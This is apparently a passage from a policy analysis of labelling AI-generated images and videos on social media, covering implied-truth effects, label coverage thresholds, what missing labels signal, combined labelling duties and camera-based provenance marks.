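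*It Works When It Works*, by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), reports that labelling had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. The researchers' explanation is that labels led people to infer that unlabelled images were human-made but also made them more sceptical of images in general, and these two reactions cancelled out. The overall result is better supported than this explanation, because researchers can randomly assign who sees a label but not who becomes sceptical. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a UK survey experiment, a label on one article didn't make people more concerned about online misinformation in general, so any added scepticism may be narrow.

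### The older problem with fact-check labels

In 2020, research on fact-checking by Pennycook, Bear and colleagues described an *implied truth effect*, in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people find the headlines without warnings more accurate. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the increase in the first of their experiments at 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the fall for headlines with a warning at 3.2 points. Larger, more noticeable warnings increased both effects, but the unwanted one remained about a third the size of the intended one.

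First Draft raised the same concern about synthetic media early on in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, asking whether labels would have an "implied un-manipulated effect". AI labels share this problem with fact-checks, even though they concern only how content was made, because viewers also use them to judge whether it is true.

Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on coverage. If a label lowers belief in a labelled fake by 9.1 points and raises belief in an unlabelled one by 1.9, average belief in fakes falls as long as coverage is above

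1.9 / (9.1 + 1.9) ≈ 17%

The figures from the first fact-checking experiment give a threshold of about 26%. Rijsbosch and colleagues measured 33% coverage for deepfakes on risky topics, which is above both thresholds. This comparison assumes that the effects are the same at every level of coverage and, less plausibly, that a believed fake does equal harm whoever posts it.

### What a missing label says about a post

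Viewers aren't foolish to treat a missing label as evidence, because labels remove some of the AI content from the unlabelled pile. How much they can infer depends on the share of posts that are AI-generated (*a*) and on coverage (*c*). If no real post has a label, the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated is

a(1 − c) / [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)]

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 posts are AI-generated and 40% of those have a label. The remaining 180 AI posts sit among 700 real ones, so an unlabelled post is AI-generated about 20% of the time. The table gives the result for other feeds:

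| Share of posts that are AI-generated | No labels | 40% coverage | 59% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 60% | 47% | 38% | 13% |

The middle row is a plausible guess for some searches. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues coded, 28% of posts were AI-generated or 3D-rendered, although a fifth of the sample came from searches for AI terms. In such a feed, 40% coverage only lowers the chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated from three in ten to two in ten. At 90% coverage, an unlabelled post is real 24 times out of 25, so it becomes reasonable to trust it.

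By this standard, the participants in the German experiment underreacted. Half of their twelve pictures were AI-generated and half of those had a label, so six of the nine unlabelled pictures were real. Someone who knew these proportions would have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was real by 17 points, from 50% to 67%. The participants, who didn't know the proportions, raised their ratings by 2 points.

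Viewers on social media don't know the proportions either, which vary by platform. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 22 had no policy on labelling AI content. On a platform that labels nothing, a missing label is no evidence of whether AI made a post, but a viewer who has just come from TikTok may not realise that.

### Whether combined duties close the gap

A legislator could try to raise coverage by giving duties to uploaders, providers and platforms at once, as China does. Suppose 40% of uploaders declare their AI content, providers mark 90% of files, 60% of the marks survive until upload, and platforms recognise 60% of the surviving marks. The first two figures and the last are close to what researchers have measured, while the survival rate is an assumption. Marks then identify

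0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 32%

of AI posts. If a post's chance of having a readable mark doesn't depend on whether the uploader declares it, a post misses out on a label only when both methods fail, and coverage is

1 − (0.6 × 0.68) ≈ 59%

But the marks might identify only posts that uploaders have already declared. Coverage would then be 40%, the same as with declarations alone. If the marks identified only undeclared posts, coverage would be 72%.

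The next table shows what better marks and better checks could add. "Complete overlap" means that the method that finds fewer posts finds none that the other misses.

| Change | Coverage if failures are independent | Coverage with complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 40% |
| Platforms recognise every surviving mark | 72% | 54% |
| 95% of marks survive | 71% | 51% |
| Both | 91% | 86% |

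Both improvements together would raise coverage to about 90%, even if many uploaders never declared anything. Overlap would also matter far less, because marks alone would be enough to identify most posts. But these estimates are averages over all uploaders, and the uploaders who matter most are probably not typical.

### Why the failures coincide

The uploader often controls both the file and the answer to the upload form's question about AI use. Someone who wants people to believe a fake flood is real will answer "No", and has the same reason to use a model that adds no mark or to remove the mark from the file. Someone who openly posts AI art may declare it and upload the file straight from the app with its mark intact, so the post has two signals when one would have been enough.

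A video can also end up with neither a mark nor a declaration without anyone intending to deceive. Forwarding it through a messaging app can destroy the mark and separate the video from the only person who could have declared it AI-generated.

An example shows how an average can hide this. Imagine that honest uploaders post 80% of AI content. They declare half of it, and platforms find readable marks on 40%. Deceivers post the other 20%, declare none of it and leave a readable mark on only 2%. The totals are the same as before, with 40% declared and 32% identified by marks:

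| | Share of AI posts | Coverage | Share of unlabelled AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest uploaders | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Deceivers | 20% | 2% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 56% | 100% |

Overall coverage drops only from 59% to 56%, so a regulator looking at the average would hardly notice. But only 2% of deceptive posts have a label, far below the 17% at which labels start to reduce average belief in fakes. With the effects measured in the German experiment, labelling would raise average belief in deceptive posts by about 1.7 points, or 0.9 points with the smaller effect for AI pictures.

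Viewers then learn almost nothing from a missing label on the posts they most need to know about. If a viewer thinks a flood clip is equally likely to be real or a deceiver's fake, learning that it has no label should lower their estimate of the chance that it's fake from 50% to 49.5%.

The available data fit this account but can't prove it. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues coded, 33% of the 43 deepfakes about risky topics had labels, while 58% of AI posts in general had some kind of disclosure. Only one of the 43 deepfakes had an AI keyword in its caption. The researchers couldn't see what the uploaders intended, and some may have reposted clips they believed were real.

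Data on overlap are even scarcer. In the example with 40% of posts declared, 13% of all AI posts would have both a declaration and a recognised mark if the two were independent, and 32% would if they overlapped completely. Outsiders can look for posts with both kinds of label only on TikTok, where the data show whether the creator, the platform or both applied the label. Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't tell when both had labelled a post on Instagram, and they couldn't reliably distinguish creator labels from platform labels on X and YouTube. Even a full count of posts with both labels wouldn't show whether declarations and marks are independent, because nobody knows how many AI posts have neither.

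A platform could learn more from videos made with its own AI tool, if it keeps records that identify them even without a mark. It could compare how often uploaders declare videos that still have the mark and videos that have lost it. A much lower rate for those that have lost it would show that marks and declarations tend to fail on the same videos, at least for that tool, although serious deceivers would probably use another one.

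### Marking real recordings at the camera

Camera makers can instead mark authentic recordings. The camera signs a record when it takes a picture, much as an AI tool does with Content Credentials, and the platform tells viewers that the picture came from a camera. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice in the description of some videos with suitable credentials.

The main advantage of marking camera recordings is that forgers gain nothing by deleting the mark. To pass off a fake as a recording, they have to obtain a false signature, which is much harder than deleting an AI mark. People with genuine footage also have a reason to preserve the mark.

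Labelling real content might also counter the implied authenticity effect. Pennycook and colleagues tested "Verified" labels on true headlines alongside warnings on false ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that this removed the extra belief in unlabelled headlines, and they propose testing a label such as "Human-made" on pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues say misinformation may not be the larger problem, citing a review of 67 papers in which people were more inclined to doubt true news than to believe false news. Their own participants were also too sceptical overall.

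A camera mark could even help with the old flood video. If the signed record contains a reliable date, a platform can show that the footage presented as breaking news is three years old, which an AI label could not do.

A camera mark doesn't prove that a caption is true or that the scene wasn't staged. Someone can also point a camera at a screen showing an AI video, and the camera will correctly mark the footage as filmed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of a record of origin with the credibility of the content. Viewers could therefore trust a real photograph with a false caption more because it has a camera mark.

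Adoption of camera marks is at an early stage. Leica put Content Credentials into a camera in 2023 and Google added them to photos from its Pixel 10 phones in 2025, but California's requirement for new devices doesn't begin until 2028. Until most people own such a device, viewers can infer very little from a missing camera mark. The editing apps and platforms that remove AI marks can also remove camera marks, so viewers may not see a mark even on a photo from a new phone.

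Wider adoption creates a second absence problem, this time for honest people. Take the feed with 300 AI posts and 700 real ones again, and suppose that platforms label 59% of the AI posts, which leaves 123 unlabelled. The meaning of having neither an AI label nor a camera mark then changes as camera marks spread:

| Real posts with a visible camera mark | Real posts with neither | AI posts with neither | Chance that a post with neither is AI-generated |
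|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 123 | 15% |
| 50% | 350 | 123 | 26% |
| 90% | 70 | 123 | 64% |

At 90%, most viewers would be right to suspect a video with no information about its origin, but 70 genuine posts would also be suspected. These posts would come disproportionately from people with old or cheap phones, people whose editing software discards the mark, and witnesses who remove identifying data because they fear reprisals.
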